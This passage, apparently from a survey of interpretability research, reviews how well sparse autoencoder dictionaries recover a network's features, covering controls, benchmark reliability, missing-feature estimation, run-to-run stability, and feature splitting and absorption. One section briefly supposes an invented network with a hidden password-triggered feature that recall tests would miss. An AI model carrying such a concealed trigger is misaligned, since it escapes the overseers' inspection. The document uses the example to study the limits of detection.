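A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will match some concepts by luck. Suppose an unrelated latent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the matching rule for a given concept. With 1,000 such latents, the chance of at least one false match is about 10%, and with 100,000, a false match is almost certain. Recall therefore tends to rise with the dictionary's width even if the extra latents are meaningless.

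Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same width. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is solid or striped, and checked whether the latents matched to that attribute changed as expected. Wider dictionaries matched the labels better, but their matched latents tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. This suggests that some of the apparent improvement in matching came from latents that merely tend to be active in the same pictures as the attribute.

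An untrained SAE is an easy control to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder ones, in which most of the SAE learns normally but one part stays random. The researchers trained them on a middle layer of a small Gemma 2 model, with 73,728 latents each. These are the results for BatchTopK, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one latent | With five latents | Editing facts |
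|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to a random start | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The researchers look for a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, by picking the most relevant latents and training a probe on them. Guessing would score 0.5. To edit a fact, they might change latents so that the model's answers place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. Separately, a language model described latents and predicted from the descriptions when they would be active. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the one whose directions stayed close to their random starting values.

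The claim in the paper's summary that the controls "match" trained SAEs is a little too strong. Across all models and layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for finding a concept with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, a dictionary with random directions scored 0.69 where a trained one scored 0.72, so a score of 0.72 is very weak evidence that the trained directions are right.

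The second control is also less random than it sounds. The researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it can still move towards a useful one. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the score for editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for finding a concept fell from 0.66 to 0.64. These drops are small, so the main result does not depend on this movement.

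*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) found a similar pattern in models of satellite images. Each latent matched far fewer concepts, such as water or cropland, than the entries of the original activations did, both in the trained dictionaries and in a dictionary with random directions. The smaller number of matches therefore doesn't show that training separated the concepts. Only reconstruction clearly distinguished the trained dictionaries from the random one. In one of the two models, the trained dictionaries left an eighth as much variance unexplained.

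A control can also randomize the network instead of the dictionary. Benson and colleagues cite work on language models in which dictionaries for untrained networks scored about as well on common tests as dictionaries for trained ones. Even an untrained network's activations depend on which words are in the text, so a latent for a particular word can look meaningful without reflecting anything the network has learned. The chess and Othello dictionaries passed this control, probably because a list of moves doesn't directly give the pieces' positions, so the network has to compute them.

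The two random controls therefore guard against different mistakes. If a dictionary beats one with random directions, learning its directions helped with the task. If it beats a dictionary for an untrained network, the score depends on something the network learned. Claiming that a dictionary has found a network's own features requires both results.

### Whether the benchmarks can tell dictionaries apart

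Most researchers use the tests in SAEBench instead of making their own reference lists. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, examined six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

One check was to run each test five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed. Scores varied little on some tests and a lot on others. On the standard test of finding a concept with one latent, a difference between two dictionaries is reliable from a single run of each only if it is at least about 0.035. The gap between trained and random directions in the table above is 0.03, so a researcher who ran each version once could easily have ranked them wrongly.

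Chanin also tested the dictionaries repeatedly during training. A good measure should generally rise as a dictionary learns, but two of the six could fall:

- Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the latents most important for one category, such as a profession, and measures whether the probe for that category suffers more than the probes for others.

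When these tests switched off 500 latents, the scores fell over the course of training, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

The most direct check used SynthSAEBench, where Chanin could calculate each dictionary's true quality. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries and added a perfect one, made from the true directions of the 4,096 most common features. On Spurious Correlation Removal at its usual setting, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Scores from Targeted Probe Perturbation, also at its usual setting, had essentially no correlation with true quality. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

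The test of finding concepts with a few latents did much better. Its scores usually rose with true quality, but they soon reached the top of the scale. With 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary identified single planted features with over 99% accuracy, although the dictionaries' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary can therefore score almost perfectly on this test even when its directions are noticeably wrong.

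Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four similar versions of one design, three times each, and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures could distinguish differences between the versions from random variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. The most reliable concept test was an updated one that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

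The audit of training and similar versions used only one language model, and the check against true quality used artificial data. Chanin cautions that a measure that passed might still be wrong for real networks. Failures are more informative than passes, because a test that can't identify a perfect dictionary under ideal conditions is unlikely to identify one elsewhere.

### Parts that nobody put on the reference list

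Recall measures the share of known features that a dictionary finds. It is not a reliable estimate of how well the dictionary finds the network's other features, because the known ones are not a random sample. They are the features that people thought of, could name and could check.

Suppose a network has 1,000 features and researchers know 200 of them. The dictionary contains 180 of those 200, for a recall of 90%. If the other 800 features are rarer or stranger, the dictionary might contain only 80 of them. It would then contain 260 of the 1,000 features, or 26%, but the recall measured on the known features would still be 90%.

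The usual methods of building the reference list make this bias worse. Known items tend to be common, and dictionaries find common features most easily. Confirming items with a linear probe also favours features stored as directions, which are what SAEs look for. Features stored in other ways can drop out of the reference list, so missing them doesn't lower the dictionary's score.

Artificial data has the same problem, because someone has to decide what to put in it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that they had not thought to imitate, as the most important limitation of their benchmark. They also had to choose how many features to include and how strongly those features overlap, because they do not know either value for a real network.

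Testing against known parts could miss features that matter for safety, such as the password feature in the invented network. Researchers would put "responds to a password" on their reference list only if they suspected a hidden password, and even then they would need an input containing the right password to test for it. The reverse test would miss the feature too, because a dictionary trained on ordinary sentences would have no latent for it.

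## Estimating how many parts have not been found

A dictionary's recall on known features can't show how many unknown features it lacks. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest, including those nobody has caught. They can use the overlap between two catches, or the number of species caught only once. Researchers could try either method on dictionaries, but dictionaries violate several of the methods' assumptions.

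### How ecologists estimate what they have not caught

Suppose an ecologist nets 100 fish from a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later the ecologist nets 80 fish, and 20 of them have marks. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, then the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the fish in the pond, which makes about 400 in all. This method is called capture-recapture. If the two catches contain *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> fish, and *m* fish are in both, the estimate is

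$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The formula also works for lists of species from two separate surveys. It assumes that every species is equally easy to find, that the surveys are independent, and that the surveyors can always tell when the same species is on both lists.

The other method needs only one sample. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces it to Fisher, Corbet and Williams's work on the abundance of animal species, and to I. J. Good, who used the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. Efron and Thisted later applied the idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating each distinct word as a species.

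Suppose a trap catches 1,000 moths, and 60 species appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next moth has a 60/1,000, or 6%, chance of belonging to a new species. This chance is the missing mass, the total frequency of all the species that the sample has not yet shown. To see why the estimate works, let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the frequency of species *j*, *n* the number of moths, and *f*<sub>1</sub> the number of species seen once. On average,

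$$\text{missing mass} = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{f_1}{n} = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p<sub>j</sub>* in each term, which is very close to 1 for any species rare enough to be missing.

The same missing mass can correspond to very different numbers of missing species. A missing mass of 6% could consist of 60 species that each make up a thousandth of the moths, or of 60,000 species that each make up a millionth. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) describes a natural extension, estimating how many new species a further batch of samples would reveal. Plotting that number against the size of the batch gives the kind of saturation curve that censuses of brain cells use.

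A moth belongs to one species, whereas an activation contains many features at once. *Scaled process priors for Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen genetic variation* (2021) treats the species problem as the special case where each individual has only one feature. For the general case, *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula, dividing the number of features that appear in exactly one sample by the number of samples. The result is the number of new features to expect in the next sample, so it can be greater than one. If 5,000 genetic variants each appear in only one of 1,000 people, the next person should add about five new variants.

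Ayed and colleagues show another way to get this number, which is to leave out each person in turn, count how many variants disappear from the list, and average the counts. They suggest that geneticists could keep sequencing until the estimate falls below a chosen level.

However, no such estimate is reliable for every possible set of frequencies. The missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so even always guessing zero would eventually give only a tiny error. A stricter test is whether the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) proved in *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* that every estimator fails this test for some set of frequencies. The Good-Turing formula passes if the frequencies have a long tail that roughly follows a power law, so relying on it requires an assumption about rare things that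 nobody has seen.

### Two dictionaries as two catches

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for a dictionary of features. One obstacle is that training fixes the list of latents, so running a trained dictionary on more text doesn't add new ones. Counting the latents that were active exactly once would help to estimate how many of the dictionary's own latents have yet to become active, but not how many features the dictionary lacks. To estimate that, researchers would have to treat each trained dictionary as one catch.

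Suppose two dictionaries each have 10,000 live latents, and 4,000 latents in one match latents in the other. Capture-recapture estimates the total number of features as 10,000 × 10,000 / 4,000 = 25,000. The two dictionaries contain 16,000 different latents between them, so about 9,000 features would still be missing.

But very different networks could produce the same 4,000 matches:

| Features in the network | How they lead to 4,000 matches | True number | Estimate |
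|---|---|---|---|
| All equally easy to find | Each run finds 40% of them | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 3,000 common and 49,000 rare | Each run finds all the common ones and a seventh of the rare ones | 52,000 | 25,000 |
| All equally easy to find | Each run finds 80% of them, but the matching rule recognises only half of the 8,000 shared ones | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| All equally easy to find | Each run finds 80% of them, and half its latents match no real feature | 6,250 | 25,000 |

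The estimate is too low when some features are more common than others. Both runs find the common features, which increases the overlap and makes it seem that little is left to find. Features that neither run could find, such as the password feature in the invented network, don't affect the estimate, however many there are. The runs may also miss the same features, because researchers usually train them on the same text with the same design.

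Failed matches make the estimate too high. Two latents might represent the same feature in slightly different directions and fall just below the similarity threshold, or they might be accidents of training that correspond to nothing in the network. Because unequal frequencies make the estimate too low, 25,000 is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

### What repeated training runs find

Researchers have measured how much dictionaries overlap but haven't used the results to estimate a total. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights.

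Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the latents in the two dictionaries one to one, maximizing the pairs' average similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

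When two dictionaries have the same width, the capture-recapture estimate is the width divided by the share of latents that match. This gives about 78,000 features for the layer of Pythia and 437,000 for the layer of Llama.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, and their results show that the equal-chance assumption behind those estimates is badly wrong. If every latent had a 42% chance of reappearing in any other run, about 1.3% of latents (0.58<sup>8</sup>) would be missing from all eight other runs. But about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary were missing from all eight, so some latents evidently reappear in almost every run and others in hardly any.

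Leaving out one run would remove about 11,500 latents (35% of 32,768) from the combined list, so by the leave-one-out version of the Good-Turing estimate, a tenth run should add nearly as many. The number of new latents fell slowly as runs accumulated, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are too few to show what would happen after a thousand, but if new latents never ran out, it would be hard to believe that each was a separate part of the network.

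Some of the unmatched latents look like real omissions. One had a good description, "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the closest latent in the other run was almost unrelated to it. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

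#### Latents that seldom reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They trained 96 dictionaries on a middle layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them.

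Few latents were close to that average. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 8 to 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and the unstable share was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When the researchers trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, which is good evidence that stability reflects something the model has learned.

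The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones and mattered less. Switching them off hardly changed the explained variance, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

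Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents were concentrated in a lower-dimensional region of activation space, and that this region was much the same from run to run. Different runs seemed to be dividing the same region in different ways, rather than each finding a different few of the network's many rare features.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could happen with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of its 100 features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 in almost every run. They also found the plane each time but divided it differently, so the latents in it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Capture-recapture applied to the 20 latents in the plane would give 20 / 0.25 = 80 features, four times the true number. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real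 model has the same cause.

#### Agreement is not the same as completeness

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely report how well separate runs agree. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a published feature or circuit is an accident of one run, and researchers have to interpret the latents again whenever they retrain. Their preferred measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one and averages the similarity over the pairs.

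On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.80. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that high agreement is achievable, despite more pessimistic readings of earlier results. Their average isn't comparable with the other study's 42%, which is the share of latents that passed a threshold. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

Agreement depended strongly on frequency. Latents active about once per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most frequently active ones had 0.96. This dependence makes capture-recapture estimates too low. It also means two dictionaries can agree well overall while both miss most of the rare features.

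Dictionaries can also agree imperfectly when no features are missing. In one test, Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on artificial data with only 80 features. The dictionaries recovered the features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their agreement with each other was only 0.77. The spare latents explain much of the gap. The score against the true features counts only the best 80 latents, while the score between dictionaries also counts the other 80, which had nothing new to find and could differ from one dictionary to the next.

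#### How many latents may be active

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed how much agreement can depend on one training setting. They trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents on a layer of Pythia-70m at each of three values of *k*, the number of latents active at once. They counted a latent as stable if both other runs contained a match:

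| *k* | Latents that never became active | Stable share of all latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 3.4% |

Dead latents account for part of the collapse at *k* = 256, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. The gap remained when Lim and colleagues adjusted the matching threshold for each value of *k*. A likely reason is that this layer has only 512 dimensions. A dictionary that can use 256 latents for each activation can reconstruct it in many different ways, so the data only weakly determine which directions the dictionary learns.

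The network and the text were the same at every value of *k*, so the number of features to find can't have changed. An estimate based on overlap would have to account for *k*, and nobody knows the right value for a real model. All the runs also trained on the text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably made the runs' latents easier to match.

Lim and colleagues also looked for a way to identify stable latents that takes less compute than training several dictionaries. The best single predictor of stability was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The matched latents in those regions were also active on the same tokens, so they were not just nearby directions that happened to pass the threshold. This suggests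 that runs don't always divide a crowded region arbitrarily.

### Whether wider dictionaries run out of stable latents

A wider dictionary offers another check. If a layer had only 10,000 features, the number of stable latents should stop growing once dictionaries were wide enough to hold them all. Gerasimov and colleagues report the stable share at three widths for the same layer of GPT-2, from which the numbers follow:

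| Width | Stable share | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 44.7% | About 7,300 |
| 32,768 | 44.0% | About 14,400 |
| 65,536 | 43.2% | About 28,300 |

The number almost doubles each time the width doubles, with no sign of levelling off. An overlap estimate based on the narrowest dictionaries' average reappearance rate of 75% would be about 22,000 features, fewer than the number of stable latents in the widest dictionaries.

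Most of the other layers and models that Gerasimov and colleagues tested show similar growth. The clearest exception is layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the number rose from about 8,400 to 18,600 and then only to 20,700. Nearly half the latents in that layer's widest dictionary were unstable, so the slowdown may reflect a poor fit rather than a shortage of features.

But the growth might come from wider dictionaries dividing the same parts more finely rather than finding new ones, just as extra cells can let a census split a type already on its list. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, introduces SAE stitching, a method meant to distinguish new parts from finer divisions of old ones.

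#### Adding latents from one dictionary to another

The test adds a latent from a large dictionary to a small one and measures whether the small dictionary's reconstruction improves. If the latent represents something the small dictionary lacks, the error should fall. If the small dictionary already represents it, the error should rise because the combined dictionary counts the same thing twice. For example, if the small dictionary already reconstructs a feature at its correct strength of 2, a second latent for that feature might raise the total to 4.

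Bussmann and Leask used dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for a middle layer of GPT-2. They called a latent from the larger dictionary novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one was at most 0.7, and called it a reconstruction latent otherwise. They then added the latents one at a time:

| Type of latent | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
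| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents responds to "make sure". The closest latents in the small dictionary respond to words like "suggest" and "surely" and point in quite different directions. The small dictionary's error was particularly high on text where the "make sure" latent was active. Adding all 657 novel latents to the small dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%.

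Leask and colleagues treat reconstruction latents differently. They link each one to every latent in the small dictionary that it resembles, which produces small groups of related latents, and then replace the old latents in each group with the new ones. By adding the novel latents and then swapping these groups, they could turn a dictionary of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288, with lower error on average at each stage. The swaps usually reduced the number of latents active at a time, because the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer.

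The result is strong evidence that the 768-latent dictionary was incomplete, since it lacked information that the wider dictionary had. It also shows that cosine similarity sorts the latents imperfectly, because nearly a third of the supposed refinements lowered the error when added and so also contained something new. Bussmann and Leask describe their threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for dictionaries of Gemma 2.

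A latent could also seem novel only because of the random seed, since a small dictionary trained with a different seed might have found it. This is probably a minor problem here because these dictionaries used the standard sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which over 90% of latents in small dictionaries of this kind reappeared with a different seed.

Bussmann and Leask also pooled latents from dictionaries of increasing width, adding only those with a similarity below 0.7 to everything already in the pool. Dictionaries up to a width of 12,288 gave a pool of about 10,500 latents, and continuing to 49,152 gave about 40,200, so the pool grew nearly as fast as the widest dictionary in it. The pool rebuilt activations better than a single dictionary of 98,304 latents did, but it used many more active latents, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

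Stitching can show that a dictionary is incomplete, but not that it is complete. If a wider dictionary has no novel latents, both dictionaries may still lack the same features. Researchers also have no wider dictionary to compare with the widest one they have trained.

### When a dictionary has to find a feature

A theory of what dictionaries learn could fill some of this gap by specifying which features a dictionary of a given width must contain. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes one. It assumes that a model has a fixed set of *M* atomic features, or atoms, and that every activation is a sum of at most *K* of them. If the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any dictionary with fewer than *M* entries that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* entries at once.

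Real dictionaries are too narrow to contain every atom, and their reconstructions are only approximate. The main result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Number the atoms from the most to the least frequent, and let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of inputs that contain atom *i*. A good dictionary of width *m* will find atom *i* if

$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

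The sum is the total frequency of all atoms except the *m* most common. The constant *C* depends on how exact a match the researchers want, but not on *m* or *M*.

Roughly, this is because even the best dictionary of width *m* must represent some atoms poorly, and the resulting error is at most about proportional to the sum on the right. Omitting an atom that is much more common than all those rare ones put together would cause a much larger error, so a dictionary that omitted it couldn't be close to the best one.

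Suppose that *C* is 1 and that the frequency of atom *i*, where *i* is its rank, is proportional to 1/*i*², so the tenth atom is a hundredth as common as the first. For a dictionary of 10,000 latents, the sum is about 1/10,000 of the first atom's frequency. Atom *i* therefore qualifies if 1/*i*² is at least 1/10,000, which is true of the first 100 atoms. With a million latents, only the first 1,000 atoms qualify.

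The guarantee can be weaker still. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, and there are a million atoms, then the atoms beyond the first 10,000 are together about 4.6 times as common as the most common one. With *C* equal to 1, the guarantee then covers no atoms. Dictionaries may do much better in practice, and in simulations by Peng and colleagues they recovered a far larger fraction of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

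#### What the principle assumes

The recovery principle depends on several assumptions besides the existence of atoms:

- The atoms' directions must be distinct enough that an activation determines which atoms it contains.
- The dictionary must allow the right number of latents to be active, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible.
- Any atom must sometimes occur without any other given atom. If two atoms always appeared together, no method could separate them.
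- The strengths of the atoms must vary over their whole range, without some combinations being vastly more common than others.

A feature that includes another, as "dog" includes "labrador", violates the third assumption, and Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for such families. The assumption about active latents may be just as important in practice. Their simulations suggest some leeway, but the Pythia dictionaries were almost completely unstable at *k* = 256, so a bad choice of *k* could matter a lot.

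If the assumptions hold, every atom missing from a dictionary must be rarer than the threshold. But researchers don't know *C* or the frequencies of the atoms they haven't found, so they can't calculate the threshold for a real model.

#### Testing the first two predictions

Researchers can check some of the theory's predictions without knowing those quantities. Frequent atoms should appear in a small dictionary and remain in every larger one. Two dictionaries trained on different data should share the atoms that are frequent in both datasets.

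Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors for 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. When the researchers matched latents by which texts activated them instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Latents that were active more often were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries, as the theory predicts.

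For the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Any two of these dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. As a control, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Its directions depended much more on the data, with at most 15% matching between collections and a median of 1%.

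The second result is more convincing because its control suggests that the dictionaries didn't agree merely because the collections were similar. The 70% figure is harder to assess. The theory contains an unknown constant, so it doesn't predict a particular percentage and would also be compatible with 40%. The 70% figure does count against the view that widening a dictionary replaces most of its entries with narrower ones.

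Neither test gives an estimate of *M*. A latent that persists in every larger dictionary is probably not an artifact of one dictionary's size, but the number of atoms too rare for even the largest dictionary to find remains unknown. The tests also used embedding models, whereas most dictionaries in this field describe single-token activations inside models that generate text. The percentages could be quite different for those dictionaries.

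## Deciding when to split a part and when to lump

Taxonomists have long disagreed about how finely to divide living things. Splitters treat small differences as grounds for naming a separate species, while lumpers keep similar animals together unless they see a strong reason to separate them. For example, zoologists long treated giraffes as a single species, but in 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature recognized four. Biologists had better evidence about the giraffes they already knew, and they had to decide how much difference was enough to make a separate species.

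Features raise the same question, and until someone answers it, an estimate of how many are missing has no definite meaning.

### How cell researchers set the grain

Researchers who classify brain cells use explicit rules to decide when to split or lump them. Yao and colleagues, for example, kept two clusters of mouse cells apart only if they differed in at least eight genes. A rule like this works well when there are gaps between types, but in parts of the cortex and hippocampus, the neurons' gene activity changes gradually across the region, so there is no natural place to draw a boundary.

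Suppose a strip of tissue contains thousands of neurons, and 100 genes switch off one after another, at even intervals, from one end to the other. If neighbouring types must differ in at least eight genes, the strip can hold up to 12 types. A minimum of four genes allows up to 25 types, and a minimum of 20 allows up to five. The cells are the same in every case, so the number of types mostly reflects the minimum difference we choose.

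Some teams deal with this by classifying each cell many times, leaving out part of the data each time, and marking the cell as intermediate if its type keeps changing. Arranging the types in levels also helps, because two teams can agree that the whole strip belongs to one subclass even if they cut it in different places. This is probably one reason the mouse atlases agree better on broad groups than on fine clusters.

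### Two lists of different lengths for the same activations

How finely parts are split also affects how long a dictionary is. Makelov and colleagues compared two ways of building their reference dictionary for sentences in which one name appears once and another appears twice. The data used 216 names.

One dictionary has an entry for each name that can appear once, an entry for each name that can appear twice, and two entries for which of the two names comes first. That makes 216 + 216 + 2 = 434 entries, with three active per sentence. The other dictionary has 864 entries, each combining a name with its position, such as "Mary, in first place", with two active per sentence.

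Each combined entry can equal the entry for the name plus half of the entry for the order. The two active combined entries then add up to exactly the same total as the three active entries in the shorter dictionary. In GPT-2 small, the two dictionaries gave almost the same reconstructions. Neither dictionary lacks anything that the other contains, although the combined one is twice as long.

Cell researchers at least choose their rule for splitting and lumping openly. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead sets its width and sparsity, and it is hard to predict how finely those settings will divide the network into parts.

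### Splitting

Feature splitting is the simplest effect of a wider dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe an early example in which one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with separate latents for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L.

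They measured splitting by training a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as another piece of the same feature. Dictionaries with fewer active latents split the letters into more pieces.

This kind of splitting does little harm, because anyone who wants "starts with L" can combine the two latents. Methods that divide a network's weights can also split parts.

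A wider dictionary can also merge independent features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. If "blue" and "square" each have strength 1 and are at right angles, the sparsity penalty is 2 for the pair but only √2, or about 1.41, for a single latent pointing halfway between them. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss, but none of its latents is active for every blue shape.

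### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Absorption is more misleading than ordinary splitting because the general latent stays on the list and still seems to work. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, proved for a case with two features that the usual training loss favours it.

Let *g* be the direction of a general feature, "starts with S", and *s* the direction of a specific one, "is the word 'short'". Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The specific feature never occurs without the general one. An ideal dictionary has a latent for each feature, and both latents are active on "short".

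Now move a share δ of the general feature into the specific latent, where δ is between 0 and 1:

1. Change the specific latent's direction from *s* to *s* + δ*g*, so that it supplies part of the general feature whenever it is active.
2. Change what the general latent's encoder looks for from *g* to *g* − δ*s*, so that the latent's strength falls to 1 − δ on "short" but stays at 1 on other words starting with S.

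The reconstruction for "short" is still perfect:

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s+\delta g) = g+s$$

Other words starting with S are unaffected. If *p* is the probability that both features are present and *q* the probability that only the general one is, the average sum of the latents' strengths is

$$q + p\,(2-\delta)$$

This sum falls steadily as δ rises. At δ = 1, the general latent does not activate on "short", and the sum has dropped from *q* + 2*p* to *q* + *p*.

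The proof penalizes only the strengths, so making the specific latent's direction longer costs nothing. The standard loss also multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, which changes the average penalty to

$$q + p\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

This falls more slowly, from *q* + 2*p* to about *q* + 1.41*p*, but it also keeps falling until δ = 1. Penalizing length therefore doesn't remove the incentive.

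Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training small SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, each latent matched one feature perfectly. They then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present on 25%. The latent for the rarer feature absorbed the more common feature, whose own latent was then silent on a fifth of the inputs where it should have been active.

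A recall test could easily miss absorption. The general latent's direction still matched the general feature exactly, so a test that compares directions would count that feature as found. After full absorption, the specific latent points halfway between the two features. Its cosine similarity with its own feature is 0.71, just above the 0.7 threshold that several studies use for a match.

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to TopK dictionaries, where the gain comes from the general latent turning off completely, which frees one of the limited active slots for another latent. One latent can replace two without losing accuracy only if the strengths of the two features keep a constant ratio. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary in their artificial data, absorption became partial. With both features at strength 1, the general latent had an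 activation of only 0.22, and when the general feature dropped to 0.75, the latent switched off.

#### The word "short"

The same thing happens in a real model. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and studied the activations at that word. One latent in a public dictionary of about 16,000 seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a probe detects the letter in the activation.

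Instead, another latent is active, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually does on the words it responds to, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

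The researchers then switched off each latent and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. Switching it off had little effect if they had already removed the part of its direction that aligned with the probe's. This is strong evidence that the latent for one word was carrying the information about that word's first letter.

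To see how common this is, they looked for words whose first letter the probe identified correctly while every latent for that letter was inactive. They counted absorption if one other latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the answer than any other. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

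The thresholds in this test came from inspecting examples, so the exact rates are somewhat arbitrary. The rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent is still weakly active. The test also covers only one kind of feature, and it doesn't work in the model's later layers, where the information about the letter has moved to another position.

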